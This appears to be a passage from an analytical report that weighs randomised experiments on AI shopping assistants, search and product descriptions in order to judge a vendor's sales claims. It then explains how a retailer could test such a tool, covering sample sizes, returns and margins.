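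The control group also got no help. Being turned away may have annoyed some of them enough to leave, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. Fang and colleagues checked this with further tests, in which the chatbot did about as well as human staff. When it could pass difficult questions to a person, sales were 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with human staff alone. The 11.5% figure is less certain because it was statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

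Zorluoğlu's unanswered message from Bali resembles the situation in this experiment. Shops could gain a good deal from an assistant if they leave such questions unanswered, but should expect less if they already answer them quickly.

#### Search and product descriptions

The search test covered customers who wrote in Arabic, Japanese and Polish. The platform stores its product data in English and translates each search before looking for matches, and the AI version tried to work out what the shopper meant as it translated. The test is weak evidence for Loops's expansion to Japan, even though it included Japanese customers, because a Japanese shop with a Japanese catalogue doesn't have the translation problem that the AI was solving.

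For the descriptions test, AI wrote text for about 45,000 products that the platform sold itself. Nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no text, because their Chinese suppliers mostly describe products in pictures. Part of the 2.1% gain probably came from having any readable description. Retailers with sparse product descriptions could see a similar gain from Loops's product enrichment, while a brand like Mavi may already describe its clothes well enough.

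#### What changed, and for whom

Where sales rose, it was mainly because more people bought something. The average amount buyers spent didn't clearly change in any of the five tests. Loops promises merchants more conversions and a higher average order value in its Shopify app listing, but these tests don't support the claim about order value.

AI could also raise sales by misleading people, who would then send the products back. Returns did not increase over the year they were tracked. They fell by 3.9% among customers who saw the AI-written descriptions and by 11.4% in the marketing test. This is reassuring, although some unhappy customers keep a cheap product because returning it abroad is too much trouble.

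New and infrequent customers benefited more than experienced ones, probably because regular customers already know how to find things. A supermarket with many loyal shoppers might therefore gain less than one with similar traffic but fewer of them.

Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the applications together add about $5 in sales per customer each year. The four include the marketing messages, whose effect on sales wasn't statistically significant, so part of that total is doubtful.

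### A larger effect at a South African fashion shop

Solenya's own test, which Gawronsky describes, found much larger gains from search. It covered nearly a million sessions at MyRunway, a South African discount fashion shop with more than 500 brands and messy product data. Solenya compared its search engine, which handles sentences and photos, with the shop's existing keyword search. It also compared its system for ordering category pages to suit each visitor with a page order based on popularity.

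| | Change in conversion | Change in revenue | 90% interval for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New search | +9.9% | +14.1% | +8.0% to +20.5% |
| Personalised category pages | +13.5% | +16.7% | +10.5% to +23.2% |
| All tested features together | +19.9% | +27.1% | +14.0% to +41.9% |

Solenya counted everyone it assigned to a feature, including people who never used it. This avoids the selection problem in the A101 comparison and makes the results more impressive, since non-users lower the average. As in the platform tests, the average order didn't get bigger. Part of the revenue gain came from more people returning to the shop.

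The test has weaknesses too. Solenya sells the products, and only its own staff checked the analysis. A website redesign ran at the same time and gave 10% of users every new feature at once, so Solenya had to separate the effects statistically. Gawronsky writes in one place that sessions were assigned at random, but elsewhere refers to assigned users. If sessions were assigned, one person could have seen both versions on different days, and the effect on return visits would be hard to interpret.

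The test is also relevant to Loops's argument for a single system. Solenya's two AI products each helped, but Solenya found no sign that they worked better together than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.80). Modest interactions are hard to detect, though, and Solenya didn't test a chat assistant that shares data with search.

### How far these results apply to Loops

The tests make it plausible that Loops raises sales. Each of its main functions resembles something that worked in at least one randomised test, apart from virtual try-on, which neither study covered. But the largest effect on conversion was 21.7%, far below 83%, and it was among people who would otherwise have had no answer to their question.

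The gain seems to depend heavily on the system a shop already has. Better search raised sales by 2.9% on a mature platform that already used machine learning, and revenue by 14.1% at a shop with plain keyword search and poor data. The October coverage doesn't describe what A101 and Mavi used before, so they could be closer to either case.

Loops could also do better than the platform did in 2023 and 2024. Language models have improved a lot since then, so a current assistant should make fewer mistakes and handle harder questions. But the shops' old systems have improved too, so Loops's advantage over them may have grown less than the models have improved.

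For a typical retailer, a rise of a few per cent in total sales seems a reasonable guess, with 10% or more possible where search is bad or nobody answers shoppers' questions. A few per cent would be valuable to a large chain, but it would need a careful test to detect the change.

### How a retailer could test it properly

A retailer should randomly assign visitors, not sessions, to groups and keep each person in the same group throughout. Logged-in customers are easy to track. For others, the shop can use a cookie, a small file in the browser, although someone who switches from phone to laptop may end up in both groups.

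The analysis then has to include all visitors in each group. If the retailer compares the control group with only the visitors who opened the assistant, the selection problem returns, because the control group includes browsers who would have ignored the assistant.

#### How many visitors?

For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

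Here n is the number of visitors in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the conversion rates without and with the tool. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference.

| Conversion rises from 2.0% to | Relative rise | Visitors needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3.66% | 83% | 1,600 |
| 2.20% | 10% | 81,000 |
| 2.06% | 3% | 870,000 |

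If Loops raised every visitor's chance of buying by 83%, a small shop could confirm it within weeks. But if only a fifth of visitors used the tool and it had that effect on them, the overall rise would be about 17%, and a test would need roughly 30,000 people per group to detect it.

A101 has more than enough customers to run such a test. Its combined app gets about 10 million users a month, according to Habertürk, and a test with 81,000 people in each group would need fewer than 2% of them. Detecting a rise as small as 3% would need less than a fifth of them. Ekstra gets only part of this traffic, so a test there might take longer. Most Shopify merchants are far too small to detect a 3% rise and would have to rely on tests at bigger shops.

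The retailer should choose the length of the test and its main measure in advance. Otherwise, someone will be tempted to stop the test on a good day or try different measures until one looks impressive. The test should cover several full weeks, including ordinary days and big sales. A longer test also shows whether people keep using the assistant once it is no longer new.

#### Returns and margins

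More orders don't always mean more profit. Suppose each group has 100,000 visitors, and each order brings in $15 after the cost of the goods. The assistant raises orders by 10%, but it gives a $2.50 discount on half of them, and slightly more customers return their purchases. Each return costs the shop $8 plus the margin on that order.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 2,000 | 2,200 |
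| Share returned | 10% | 12% |
| Average margin per order | $15.00 | $13.75 |
| Margin on orders kept | $27,000 | $26,620 |
| Cost of returns | $1,600 | $2,112 |
| Left for the shop | $25,400 | $24,508 |

The shop sells more but earns 3.5% less, even before paying for the software. These numbers are invented, and the platform tests didn't find more returns. But prices were the same in both groups in those tests, whereas Loops's app requests permission to edit discounts. A retailer should therefore compare profit per visitor after the return period has passed. It should also count any savings on service staff, which could make the assistant worthwhile even if sales don't change.

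#### Testing product enrichment

Product enrichment is harder to test because it changes the catalogue that everyone uses. A shop can enrich a random half of its products and compare their sales with the rest, but this can exaggerate the benefit. A shopper who buys an enriched parka might otherwise have bought a raincoat from the other half. The enriched products would then sell better without increasing the shop's total sales.

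Fang and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of descriptions by showing the old and new text to different customers. A retailer could do the same with Loops if it kept both versions of each record and gave each group of customers a search index built from only one version.
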